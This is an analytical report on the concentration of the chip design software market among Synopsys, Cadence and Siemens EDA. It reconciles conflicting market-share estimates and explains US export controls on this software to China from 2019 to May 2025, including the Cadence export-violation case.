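# Market concentration in chip design software and China's dependence on it

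## What chip design software does and why three firms sell most of it

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software, and some special hardware, that engineers use to design, simulate and check chips. It turns a written description of what a chip should do into a layout that a factory can make. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most of it. The first two are American, and Siemens EDA is a US-based company that the German group Siemens bought in 2017, when it was called Mentor Graphics. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), a study from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, estimates their combined share at over 85 percent. Chinese chip designers rely on the same three vendors, and since 2022 the United States has restricted what those vendors may sell them.

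The restrictions rest on the idea of a chokepoint, an input that is indispensable, hard to replace and supplied by so few firms that a government can withhold it. Kleinhans (2022) argues in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma* that EDA is one, at least for the medium term and for the most advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the restrictions. BIS calls the software ECAD in its rules, and its Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled American items without a licence.

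The traditional customers for EDA software are fabless firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, which design chips and pay foundries to make them. Foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, own the factories. Each generation of a foundry's manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres (28 nm, 7 nm, 3 nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. At about 3 nm and below, the gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET) replaces the older FinFET design, and EDA software has to support the new shape.

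### One chip, from code to factory

Engineers start designing a chip by writing code in a hardware description language, almost always SystemVerilog. The code specifies which data move between which storage cells (registers) at each tick of the chip's clock. For example, one line might specify that register C takes the sum of registers A and B at the next tick. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a firm typically writes only 20 to 30 percent of this code itself. It licenses the rest as ready-made circuit blocks, called semiconductor IP, such as processor cores from Arm or memory controllers from Synopsys.

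Before anyone draws a circuit, the firm must check that the code is right. A software simulator runs it, applies inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. Engineers define which inputs are legal, and the tool generates millions of random combinations of them, because the worst bugs tend to occur in cases that nobody thought to write down. Simulating a whole chip is slow, so firms also load the design onto emulators, large machines that imitate the chip about a thousand times faster than a simulator does. This lets programmers start an operating system on the design months before the chip exists. This kind of checking takes 60 to 70 percent of design time.

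Next, a synthesis tool converts the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. For the sum of A and B, it picks gates from the foundry's library of standard cells (tens of thousands at TSMC's 2 nm node) and tries thousands of alternatives to find a good compromise between speed, area and power. A separate program then proves mathematically that the netlist computes the same function as the code. Synopsys released the first commercial synthesis tool, Design Compiler, in 1987, and it still leads.

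Place and route gives every gate a position on the chip and draws the wires between them, over ten to nineteen layers of metal. This takes dozens of rounds over two to three months, because moving one gate to shorten a wire can displace another gate.

The next step is signoff, the final checks of timing, power and layout that a design must pass before manufacture. Timing analysis adds up the delays along every path. At 5 GHz, the clock ticks every 0.2 nanoseconds, so the signals from A and B must pass through the adder and its wires and settle at C within that time. They must do so at every "corner", meaning each combination of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature that the chip may meet. Designers checked five to seven corners at 28 nm and now check 20 to 30 or more at 3 nm.

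In physical verification, the tool checks the layout against the foundry's geometric rules, of which there are more than 25,000 at 3 nm. It also works out what circuit the drawn shapes form and checks that it matches the netlist. The firm then exports the layout as a file, usually in GDSII, a format that dates from 1978, and sends it to the foundry, which uses it to make the masks. Engineers call this release the tapeout. For a chip at 7 nm or below, getting from code to tapeout takes 12 to 24 months.

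### Who leads at which step

No vendor leads everywhere. The shares below are estimates by one analyst firm and are best read as rough magnitudes.

| Step | Leading tool | Estimated share | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | VCS (Synopsys) | 45–50% | Xcelium (Cadence), 40–45%; Questa (Siemens EDA) |
| Emulation | Palladium (Cadence) | 55–60% | ZeBu (Synopsys), 35–40% |
| Synthesis | Design Compiler (Synopsys) | 84–85% | Genus (Cadence) |
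| Timing signoff | PrimeTime (Synopsys) | over 90% | Tempus (Cadence) |
| Physical verification | Calibre (Siemens EDA) | over 85% | IC Validator (Synopsys), Pegasus (Cadence) |

Synopsys and Cadence software handles place and route for nearly every advanced chip. Analog circuits work with continuous voltages, and engineers still lay them out mostly by hand. Kundojjala and colleagues see no credible competitor to Cadence's Virtuoso for these circuits.

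Older figures from another source are similar. Wally Rhines, who ran Mentor Graphics from 1993 to 2017, wrote on the industry site SemiWiki that the leading supplier in each of the forty largest product segments has an average share of 67 percent, and that hardly any leader has less than 40 percent. So the market is closer to a set of near-monopolies divided among three firms than to three-way competition in every segment.

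Customers often need software from more than one of the three vendors. Kleinhans notes that only these three vendors' software covers the entire design flow, but the flow has more than 40 steps and chip designers regularly mix tools. Most large chip companies license simulators from at least two of the three. A firm that synthesises with Design Compiler, draws its analog parts in Virtuoso and checks the layout with Calibre is a customer of all three. However, Synopsys told investors in early 2023 that roughly two-thirds of 3 nm designs used its flow exclusively. That figure is the company's own and probably refers to the steps from synthesis to timing signoff rather than to every tool on a project.

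### Why customers stay

Because the tools run in sequence, replacing one in the middle of a project is expensive. A new synthesis tool, for example, picks different gates for the same function, so the old positions and wires no longer fit, and the engineers have to repeat place and route, signoff and physical verification. Switching between projects is easier, but the engineers still lose the benefit of their experience with the old tool. Wong and colleagues report that the choice between the two main place-and-route tools often depends on which one the team knows better. The US Federal Trade Commission's May 2025 *Complaint* over Synopsys's purchase of the simulation company Ansys also describes high switching costs and customers who keep the same tools for long periods. SemiAnalysis puts annual customer retention above 95 percent for core tools and above 99 percent for signoff and analog.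 Customers announce trials of rival tools mostly to bargain, and the trials end when the current vendor offers a discount of 15 to 25 percent.

If a leading-edge chip comes back from the foundry with a serious fault, correcting and remaking it costs $50–100 million and takes six to twelve months. In a 2022 industry survey cited by EDACafe (2023), only 24 percent of chip projects produced a working chip on the first attempt. Fabless firms spend about $80,000–150,000 per engineer each year on tools, IP and verification, or $16–30 million for a team of 200. Even free software from a newcomer would save such a team less in a year than one additional failure would cost. This argument is much weaker at older nodes, where masks are far cheaper.

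The foundries add a barrier that money alone does not remove. A design tool cannot be used for a particular factory without that factory's process design kit (PDK), which contains cell dimensions, delay tables for each corner, transistor models and the design rules. Foundries develop these kits with the EDA vendors about 24 months before production. For Intel's 18A process, early customers had version 0.3 of the kit in September 2022, Intel released the final version 1.0 in July 2024, and its first 18A processors went on sale in January 2026. A toolmaker that had to wait for version 1.0 would have started 22 months late. Access depends on confidentiality agreements and standing with the foundry. The three vendors get the kits early as partners, while universities may get a limited subset many years later.

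Foundries also specify which signoff tools their customers must use. TSMC requires a layout to be "Calibre-clean", and Samsung and Intel do the same, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. This requirement may not be fully exclusive, since Wong and colleagues describe the Synopsys and Cadence equivalents as deeply entrenched at the foundries too, but that does not help a fourth vendor. Kleinhans adds that a foundry may well prefer an oligopoly, because each additional toolmaker requires more joint work on every new process.

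### Contracts and licences

The largest 50 to 100 customers sign multi-year agreements that bundle much of a vendor's catalogue for one annual payment. A secondary tool in the bundle appears to be free, so customers have little reason to test a competitor's version, and their finance departments cannot see what a single tool, such as synthesis, costs. A customer that wants to leave has to negotiate for 20 or more tools separately. SemiAnalysis estimates that a contract worth $10 million a year in 2020 renewed at $12–14 million in 2025 with no additional engineers.

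Under these agreements, vendors increasingly sell tokens instead of one licence per seat. The tokens form a shared pool of computing capacity that any engineer can use on any tool. AI features, which run hundreds of design variants automatically, can multiply a project's token use three- to fivefold. More AI features are coming. Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI in September.

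Most of the software is now sold on time-based licences. The customer pays for a term, gets every update during it, and loses access when it stops paying. Under the perpetual licences that used to be normal, a customer could keep using the version it had bought, and paid 15 to 20 percent a year for maintenance. In a downturn, many customers skipped the maintenance and kept using the old version. The vendors ended that option between roughly 2005 and 2015 for commercial reasons, but the change also means that customers lose access if a government forbids the vendors to renew their licences.

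It is less clear how much revenue arrives this way. Kundojjala and colleagues give 70 to 83 percent for Synopsys and Cadence. But Synopsys reported only 41.7 percent of its revenue as coming from time-based products in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, according to the investor site Zacks. The higher range presumably includes other recurring income, such as maintenance, and the Ansys purchase has changed Synopsys's mix of revenue.

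### Why newcomers end up inside the three

EDA vendors spend more than 35 percent of their revenue on research and development, and a firm with two-thirds of a segment can spread that cost over far more customers than a challenger can. Jay Vleeschhouwer, a financial analyst who has followed the industry for 25 years, described the problem this creates for start-ups in an interview with Smith (2022), *Griffin Securities' Jay Vleeschhouwer Offers Wall Street View of EDA Industry*. The markets for synthesis and place and route are large but very hard to enter. A start-up that solves a niche problem can enter, but its market is too small to interest investors and it lacks a sales force. It usually sells itself to one of the big vendors, which can offer the product to all their customers at once.

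The big vendors have a reason to prefer buying software to building it. In the late 1980s Mentor Graphics was the largest EDA company, with revenue of $380 million in 1989. It decided to rewrite its whole software suite as "Release 8.0". While the project ran years late, Cadence overtook Mentor in software revenue. Mentor reported its first quarterly loss in April 1991, then a loss of $61.6 million for the year, and cut 15 percent of its staff. Release 8.0 was slow and full of bugs when it shipped in 1992, and Mentor never regained first place.

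Mentor's failure more than thirty years ago is thin evidence for Kundojjala and colleagues' conclusion that the complexity of the code makes every attempt to start from scratch fail. Cadence released a new place-and-route tool, Innovus, in 2015 and within five years had taken 10 to 15 percentage points of share from Synopsys. But Cadence was replacing only one tool, and it already had the customers, the foundry partnerships and the rest of the flow. Mentor tried to replace everything at once, and a newcomer that wants to offer a complete flow has to do the same without Mentor's customers.

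The vendors therefore buy other companies. Synopsys had acquired more than 100 companies, business units or technologies by 2022. Its largest purchase, Ansys, closed in July 2025 for about $35 billion and added software that models heat, mechanical stress and electromagnetic effects in chips and whole products. Cadence bought BETA CAE, which makes structural analysis software, for $1.24 billion in 2024, and Siemens bought the simulation company Altair around the same time. Siemens has since turned to smaller firms, agreeing in July 2026 to buy a chip-planning company, according to Hsiao's *Siemens to acquire Precision Innovations for AI-powered chip planning* (2026). In November it agreed to buy Breker, which makes verification software, and Lauterbach, which makes debugging tools, according to Evertiq's *Siemens to acquire Breker to expand system-on-chip verification portfolio* (2026).

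Competition authorities have required changes to these deals but have not blocked them. The FTC objected to Synopsys's purchase of Ansys in three product markets where the two companies overlapped. One was software that estimates a chip's power consumption from its code, where their combined share was over 70 percent. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Orders to Aid Public Comment* sets out the remedy, which required the companies to sell the overlapping products to Keysight, a smaller supplier. Digital Watch's *EU reviews Synopsys concessions on Ansys acquisition* reports that the European Commission also asked about bundling and whether the merged company's tools would work with those of competitors. The FTC's remedy kept a second supplier in each of the three markets, but Synopsys still gained more products that it could combine in one contract.

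## Where the 70 to 90 percent estimates come from

Estimates of the three vendors' combined share run from about 70 to about 90 percent, and estimates for China cover almost the same range. Synopsys and Cadence publish their revenue, so most of the disagreement is about Siemens's EDA revenue and what else to count as EDA.

### CSET's map of the supply chain

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, mapped the industry for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They divided it into research, three production steps (design, fabrication, and assembly, testing and packaging) and inputs such as equipment, materials, EDA and semiconductor IP. They estimated each segment's share of the industry's value and each country's share of the segment's sales, mostly from 2019 data. EDA contributed 1.5 percent of the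 value. American firms had 96 percent of EDA sales, Japanese firms 3 percent, Chinese and South Korean firms less than 1 percent each, and European firms none.

The zero for Europe means that the 96 percent includes Mentor Graphics, despite its German owner. Khan and colleagues assigned each firm to the country of its own headquarters. Arm therefore appears under Europe, although its owner was Japanese. If they had gone by owner, the American share of EDA would have been about 15 points lower, since they put Mentor at 15.3 percent of the market. For a study of export controls, the headquarters rule is probably better, because American rules apply to software made in the United States regardless of who owns the company.

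The country shares come from a presentation by Wally Rhines, Mentor's former chief executive. It left out China, so Khan and colleagues added a Chinese share based on a report that Chinese toolmakers had about $50 million in revenue. They give that share as 0.5 percent of a $6.8 billion market, but $50 million is 0.7 percent of that. The 0.5 percent figure would be right if the total also included the $3.9 billion IP market, which they otherwise keep separate.

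Khan and colleagues also used their own judgement to rate China's capability in each segment, on a scale from high to "minimal or no capabilities". They rated EDA low, and they call any segment rated low or worse a chokepoint. Chinese EDA companies employed about 300 engineers, while Synopsys had more than 5,000. Most Chinese tools did not support processes at 14 nm or below, and only Empyrean, the leading Chinese vendor, seemed able to run a complete design flow, for certain analog and mixed-signal chips.

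In October 2022 CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) released an interactive version of the map, the *Supply Chain Explorer*. The first release drew on the 2021 paper, so it also listed EDA as 96 percent American. Lin quotes this figure in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, but it does not independently confirm the paper's estimate. Lin dates the underlying data to around 2021, while ETO's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* dates them to 2019.

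The Explorer's last update, in July 2025, added shares for individual companies and moved most segments to 2024 data, though some inputs still use figures from 2019 or 2022. The main new source is the research firm TechInsights' database of chipmaking equipment, an unlikely source for software sales. ETO also assigns companies to the country of their ultimate parent. Under that rule Siemens EDA is German, so the American share of EDA should drop to about 80 percent even if no customers switched suppliers. The Explorer has no historical series, so it cannot show whether a change in share is real. Its original 96 percent, like the CSET paper's, is best read as a baseline for 2019.

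### Five worldwide estimates

The most widely quoted breakdown by company comes from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, whose *New US EDA Software Ban May Affect China's Advanced IC Design* (2022) gives Synopsys 32 percent, Cadence 30 percent and Siemens EDA 13 percent, or 75 percent together. These figures are for 2021, and Liao (2025), in *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*, dates them the same way. They are sometimes misdated to 2024, probably because a TrendForce news item, *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025), gives 31, 30 and 13 percent for "2024", which could be the year of the sales or of the estimate.

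Jay Vleeschhouwer of Griffin Securities gave the high estimate, telling Smith in 2022 that the largest companies had about 90 percent of industry revenue, up from 75 percent in the past. He counted four companies because Ansys was still independent. *Big four — Cadence, Synopsys, Ansys, and Siemens EDA — account for over 90%* (Chakraborty, 2023) reports Vleeschhouwer's 2022 figures in more detail. Stewart Randall, a consultant who helps Western technology firms sell in East Asia, gave the low estimate in TechNode (2025), where he wrote that the three vendors have around 70 percent but gave no source.

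| Source | Year | Firms | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, from Nikkei Asia | 2019 | Three vendors | 76.5% | Not stated |
| Same | 2019 | Three vendors and Ansys | 89.4% | Not stated |
| TrendForce | 2021 | Three vendors | 75% | "EDA software" |
| Chakraborty | 2022 | Three vendors and Ansys | over 90% | Software, IP, hardware |
| TechNode | 2025 | Three vendors | about 70% | Not stated |
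| Kundojjala and colleagues | 2025 | Three vendors, with Ansys inside Synopsys | over 85% | Software, IP, emulation hardware, simulation |

Adding Ansys raises the Nikkei figure by 12.9 points, which seems too high. That share of a $6.8 billion market would be almost $880 million, but Vleeschhouwer expected Ansys's EDA business to bring in a little over $400 million in 2023. Nikkei may have included Ansys's simulation software for cars and aircraft. On Vleeschhouwer's numbers, Ansys adds only about three points, so his estimate would still be well above TrendForce's without it.

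Semiconductor IP accounts for some of the remaining gap. TrendForce forecast a market of $13.6 billion for 2024, and Synopsys's 31 percent share of that is $4.2 billion. Synopsys had revenue of about $6.2 billion that year, or $4.3 billion without its $1.9 billion from IP. Cadence's revenue without IP was roughly $4.0 billion, or 30 percent of TrendForce's market. These similar figures suggest that TrendForce leaves out IP but includes emulation hardware, despite the label "software". Counting IP raises the three vendors' share only if the total leaves out Arm, which mostly sells IP. European firms, mainly Arm, had 43 percent of IP sales in 2019.

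Siemens's share is harder to estimate because the company does not report EDA revenue separately. TrendForce gives it 13 percent. Vleeschhouwer gives it close to a fifth of the industry in most years, though less in 2022, when a fifth would have been $2.3 billion. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate its EDA revenue at $2.2–2.5 billion for 2025. If both are right, Siemens EDA barely grew in three years while the industry grew by about half. Smith (2023), in *Wall Street's Current View of EDA Industry With Jay Vleeschhouwer*, offers a partial explanation. Siemens books most licence revenue at the start of a contract, so its sales jump or fall with the timing of renewals. Vleeschhouwer estimated that sales fell about 15 percent in the second quarter of 2023, after rising 20 percent a year earlier. An estimate of Siemens's share based on a single year can therefore easily be off by several percentage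 points.

### Checking the 85 percent

The SemiAnalysis estimate is the easiest to reconstruct. Kundojjala and colleagues put the 2025 market for EDA and IP at $18 billion and attribute $8 billion of it to Synopsys, $5.3 billion to Cadence and $2.2–2.5 billion to Siemens EDA. Together, the three companies account for $15.5–15.8 billion, or 86 to 88 percent of the market.

However, Synopsys's $8 billion includes Ansys from July 2025 onwards, while the $18 billion apparently excludes most of what Ansys sells, since Kundojjala and colleagues list simulation as a separate $10 billion market. They also report that Synopsys grew only about 3 percent in fiscal 2025 without Ansys, which implies about $6.4 billion from its older business and $1.6 billion from Ansys. Without the $1.6 billion, the three vendors' share is 77 to 79 percent. This removes slightly too much, since some Ansys software is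 for chips. About 31 percent of Ansys's business is with semiconductor and other high-tech customers, and keeping that part gives a share of 80 to 82 percent. The correction is uncertain because Kundojjala and colleagues also mention pre-merger Ansys among the smaller EDA vendors, so the $18 billion may include part of its revenue. Cadence's total has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it includes structural analysis software.

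The choice of market total matters as much. The ESD Alliance, the EDA vendors' trade association within the chip industry body SEMI, publishes industry revenue every quarter. *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.5 Billion in Revenue* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025, and its figure corresponds to almost $22 billion a year. The vendors' $15.5–15.8 billion is only 71 or 72 percent of that total, which may include IP companies such as Arm that SemiAnalysis leaves out. The three companies' share can therefore be 72 or 88 percent on the same sales, depending on the total used. An estimate of 75 to 80 percent is reasonable for EDA proper, and anything near 90 percent depends on counting Ansys, using a narrow total or using a high estimate for Siemens.

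### How concentrated that makes the market

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. It runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. TrendForce's shares for 2021 give 32² + 30² + 13² = 1,024 + 900 + 169 = 2,093 for the three vendors alone. If no other firm has more than 5 percent, the remaining 25 percent of the market adds at most 125 points (five firms at 5 percent each), for a maximum of 2,218.

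The merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and the FTC issued in December 2023 class a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The SemiAnalysis figures put EDA above that line, at about 3,000 with Ansys and about 2,300 without it. Under the 2010 guidelines, which set the line at 2,500, EDA without Ansys would have been moderately concentrated.

All of these numbers are for EDA as a whole, so they understate the concentration a customer faces, because each design step needs its own tool. For synthesis alone, Design Compiler's share of about 84 percent gives an index above 7,000.

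Analysts also give different accounts of how the American share is changing. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a paper by Reinsch and Junusova for the think tank CSIS with funding from the ESD Alliance and others, describes a slow decline. Vleeschhouwer's figures show Synopsys and Cadence rising from 57–58 percent of the industry to about 70 percent in the decade to 2022. Both may be right, since the CSIS paper covers chip design as well as design tools, and American vendors can lose share in China while gaining it elsewhere.

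### The Chinese market

Randall estimates that the three vendors had over 90 percent of EDA sales in China in 2019 and around 80 percent in 2025, ten points above his worldwide figure. Other estimates are lower. The Chinese firm CCID Consulting estimated that all foreign vendors had 77 percent in 2020, according to TechNode's *The US barrs China from accessing advanced chipmaking EDA software* (2022). Liao cites industry sources who put international vendors' share at about 70 percent in May 2025.

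These estimates can't be combined into one time series. Foreign vendors as a group must hold at least as much of the market as the largest three, so combining Randall's 2019 figure with CCID's for 2020 would imply that foreign vendors lost more than 13 points of market share in about a year. CCID's figure is also hard to reconcile with the $50 million in revenue that Khan and colleagues report for Chinese toolmakers. If $50 million were the remaining 23 percent, the entire Chinese market would have been worth about $220 million, and Synopsys alone sold more than four times that in China in 2024. Chinese vendors have probably gained market share since 2019, but the estimates are too inconsistent to show how much.

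The highest recent estimate gives the three vendors 80–90 percent of a Chinese market worth $3.75 billion in 2024. It appears in an AI-generated summary that Caixin attached to its article *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025), which is one reason to check it against the vendors' accounts.

If Caixin is right, the three vendors sold $3.0–3.4 billion in China in 2024. Synopsys reported $989.5 million from China in fiscal 2024, about 16 percent of its revenue, and Cadence $550 million, or 12 percent, according to TrendForce. That totals $1.54 billion, which would leave $1.5–1.8 billion for Siemens. But SemiAnalysis estimates Siemens EDA's worldwide revenue at about $2.2–2.5 billion for 2025, so China would have to provide between 58 and 83 percent of it.

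That is not plausible. If Siemens gets about the same share of its revenue from China as the other two do, it sells $260–400 million there, and the three together sell $1.8–1.9 billion. Siemens may well sell more, since its Calibre software is especially strong in China. But even if China provided a quarter of its revenue, the three companies' total would be under $2.2 billion, less than 60 percent of Caixin's figure for the market.

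So either the share or the market size is wrong, or the two figures count different things. The market size is more likely to be the problem. A Chinese market of $3.75 billion would be 28 percent of TrendForce's worldwide total for 2024, about twice China's share of the American vendors' own sales. That figure might include IP from other suppliers, for example. If the vendors had 80–90 percent of the market, their estimated sales would imply a total of roughly $2.0–2.7 billion. Their accounts do not rule out Randall's 80 percent, but confirming it would require a reliable figure for Chinese vendors' sales.

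### What revenue does not measure

Revenue shares count only the software that customers pay for. Huawei has been unable to license American EDA tools since 2020, yet Randall's TechNode article says that its design subsidiary, HiSilicon, still relies on imported tools for its Kirin and Ascend chips. He also mentions that some Chinese firms obtain restricted technology through shell companies. Software that Huawei bought before the ban, copied, or got through an intermediary abroad adds nothing to the vendors' reported China revenue today. The extent of this use is unknown, but it makes the foreign share of tools in use higher than the foreign share of sales.

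Price differences can also make revenue share overstate or understate China's reliance on foreign tools. Tools for 3 nm cost three to five times as much as tools for 28 nm, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Suppose that 20 of 100 engineers use advanced tools at $4 each and 80 use older ones at $1 each, for a total of $160. If Chinese vendors supply half of the older tools, they serve 40 percent of the engineers but collect only 25 percent of the revenue. But if a foreign vendor cuts its price to keep a Chinese customer, it loses revenue share even though nobody has changed tools.

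The biggest problem with these estimates is that they average over all chips, which hides how much more the advanced ones depend on foreign tools. China has at least 60 EDA companies that together cover nearly every category of tool, but Randall writes that the products that have passed customer trials are mainly for analog chips or older nodes. Empyrean and its competitor Primarius may advertise support for 7 nm or even 5 nm, but only for part of the design process. A company designing at 7 nm could buy most of its tools from Chinese vendors and still need one foreign signoff tool to finish a chip. Synopsys told investors in 2019 that it had 100 percent of the market at 12 nm and below. That figure counts designs that used its tools, often alongside a competitor's, so it is not comparable with a share of revenue. It is still a better guide to what a cutoff would do to an advanced Chinese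 chip than 70 or 80 percent of sales.

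## How the United States restricted the software in 2022 and 2025

The United States has restricted exports of EDA software to China by customer, by technology and by country. It cut off Huawei through the Entity List. In August 2022, BIS restricted software for designing GAAFET chips. In May 2025, it required the three vendors to get permission for sales to anyone in China, then withdrew the requirement about five weeks later. Each control required the vendor to get an export licence from BIS, which is separate from the software licence the customer buys.

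Under these controls, software that a customer has already installed keeps running until its licence expires. But every update is a new export, so the customer stops receiving bug fixes and the versions that support a foundry's newest PDK. Engineers can still finish a chip on a process that their old version supports, but they fall behind when the foundry revises its PDK or introduces a new node.

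A vendor renews a software licence by sending a new key, a file that unlocks the software for another term. BIS specified in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that a key falls under the same control as the software it unlocks, even if it only renews existing use. BIS called this a clarification, but a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024), lists it as a notable change. A control therefore also disables installed copies if it is still in force when their licences expire.

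| Control | Who is affected | What needs an export licence | Tools for older nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Named organisations | All new software, renewals and updates | Restricted |
| GAAFET rule, 2022 | Any buyer in China | The same, but only for GAAFET design tools | Not restricted |
| Letters of May 2025 | Any buyer in China, if the vendor had received a letter | New software, renewals and updates for most EDA tools | Restricted until July 2025 |

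### The Entity List and the Cadence case

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. A year later it began to require an export licence when foreign foundries used American equipment to make chips from Huawei's designs. Huawei could still design chips with the software it had, but TSMC could no longer make them.

The list works only if vendors recognise the customers on it. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, from July 2025, describes two failures at Cadence. In the smaller one, Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron could still download Cadence software after BIS had listed them, because of gaps in Cadence's systems. They could not use most of what they downloaded, because Cadence did not send them the keys.

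The more serious failure involved the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS listed the university in February 2015 because it used American components in supercomputers that BIS believed were simulating nuclear explosions. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to it, under the customer name "Central South CAD Center", until September 2020. The address in Cadence's customer database, 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. In April 2020 a credit manager reported finding almost nothing about the customer in English or Chinese. Cadence then exported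 another $15.6 million of products to it.

The sales and loans came to $45.3 million, including about $31.9 million for hardware, $10.8 million for semiconductor IP and only $2.6 million for separate software sales. Because hardware needs installation and repair, Cadence's technicians kept visiting the campus, and one called it a "military based campus". A customer that bought only software under a false name would probably leave far less evidence.

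Cadence's American lawyers noticed the connection in September 2020, after a change in BIS's rules led them to tighten their checks. They stopped sales to the customer. But Cadence then agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared staff with the customer, and moved software and IP to Phytium until February 2021.

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls, subject to a judge's approval. Its criminal and civil penalties total more than $140 million after credits, about three times the value of the exports. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, presented the civil part as a deterrent in *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). The penalty may well make vendors more careful, but it came almost five years after the last of these sales.

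### The August 2022 rule on GAAFET software

The August 2022 rule restricts a type of software, regardless of who in China buys it. In *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), BIS created a classification number, 3D006, for ECAD software "specially designed" for developing integrated circuits with any GAAFET structure. The software must also be specially designed either to take a circuit from code to a GDSII layout or to optimise power or timing. The control took effect on 14 October 2022, two months after the rest of the rule.

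The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls, had already agreed in December 2021 to control this software. BIS put the control into effect ahead of most other decisions from that meeting because it considered the software essential to national security. It argued that GAAFETs allow faster, more efficient and more radiation-resistant chips, which would benefit military as well as commercial users. Its examples included defence and communications satellites.

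BIS also acknowledged that it was hard to define which tools the control covers. Vendors do not build separate tools for each kind of chip, and the features that make a tool suitable for GAAFETs may be trade secrets. BIS therefore asked companies which features of synthesis, routing or timing software were particularly suited to GAAFET circuits. BIS did make clear that the control applies to a tool whether or not the vendor ships it with a foundry's PDK.

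The rule affected few Chinese designs at the time because almost nobody was making GAAFET chips. Samsung had just begun making them at 3 nm, while TSMC kept the older FinFET design at 3 nm and planned to switch at 2 nm. SMIC had recently reached 7 nm, and Kleinhans expected Chinese foundries to stay near that level for the foreseeable future because export controls kept them from buying extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. The rule therefore mattered mainly to Chinese firms that wanted to use Samsung's newest process or were preparing for TSMC's next one.

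### Kleinhans's case for a medium-term chokepoint

Kleinhans published his paper in December 2022, two months after the rule took effect. He thought the GAAFET control would probably be enough if the only aim was to slow Chinese chip design. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Michael McCaul wanted much broader controls and had asked the Commerce Department to require export licences for all American EDA sales to China.

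His argument depends on how long a replacement would take. He thought it highly unlikely that any Chinese company would offer a complete set of tools for cutting-edge logic chips before 2030. He expected Chinese tools for individual design steps and for some types of chip much sooner, and he noted that export controls give Chinese firms another reason to develop them.

He also argued that controls on factories strengthen controls on software. Toolmakers need to work with a foundry, and in October 2022 the United States restricted chipmaking equipment to hold Chinese foundries at about 14 nm. Chinese toolmakers would then need to work with TSMC or Samsung on anything more advanced, and the United States could restrict that too. This part of his case is weaker, because SMIC was already making 7 nm chips, so Chinese toolmakers had at least one possible domestic partner.

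The dilemma in Kleinhans's title is that the chokepoint works only while a few companies control the market, but this concentration also makes chip design expensive for American start-ups, universities and the military. He wanted governments to support open-source EDA tools, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was already doing through OpenROAD. Google had also sponsored free PDKs for older processes, at 90, 130 and 180 nm. Anyone can download such tools, including Chinese engineers, so this policy seems at first to undermine the controls.

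Kleinhans's answer was to divide the market by node. He expected open-source tools to make design cheaper at older nodes, while the three vendors would remain dominant at the newest ones because foundries were unlikely to publish their latest PDKs. He compared this to operating systems, where Linux runs most internet servers and Windows still dominates desktops. A blogger at Cadence warned that free tools could take a lot of revenue from the vendors even if they succeeded only at older nodes. That is also a problem for Kleinhans's argument, since the vendors need revenue to pay for research on the newest nodes.

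The division by node works well with a narrow control like the GAAFET rule. It works less well with a ban on all EDA sales to a country. Such a ban is effective partly because designers of older chips also depend on American tools, and good open-source tools would weaken it by reducing that dependence.

### The December 2024 provisions

The December 2024 rule that settled the status of licence keys also restricted EDA software according to its use. A vendor needs an export licence if it knows that a customer will use the software to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A logic chip is "advanced-node" if it is made at 16/14 nm or below, or if it has FinFETs or GAAFETs.

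This rule covers far more of the chips Chinese firms design than the GAAFET rule does. It applies to a firm designing a 7 nm chip for SMIC but not to one designing a similar chip for TSMC, because TSMC would make it in Taiwan. It also depends on what the vendor knows, which under American export rules includes what the vendor has good reason to know. EDA vendors often have good reason to know where a chip will be made, since a customer that asks for help with a particular foundry's PDK reveals which foundry it plans to use.

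The same rule added a control on ECAD software for advanced packaging, which combines several chips in one package, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

### The cutoff of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to export EDA software and technology classified under 3D991 and 3E991, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks. These classifications cover ordinary EDA tools and IP, which vendors could previously sell to most Chinese companies without a licence. The requirement applied whenever a party to the transaction was located in China, including the Chinese offices of foreign chip companies, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere else. BIS said it imposed the requirement because of an "unacceptable risk" that the products would end up in military use.

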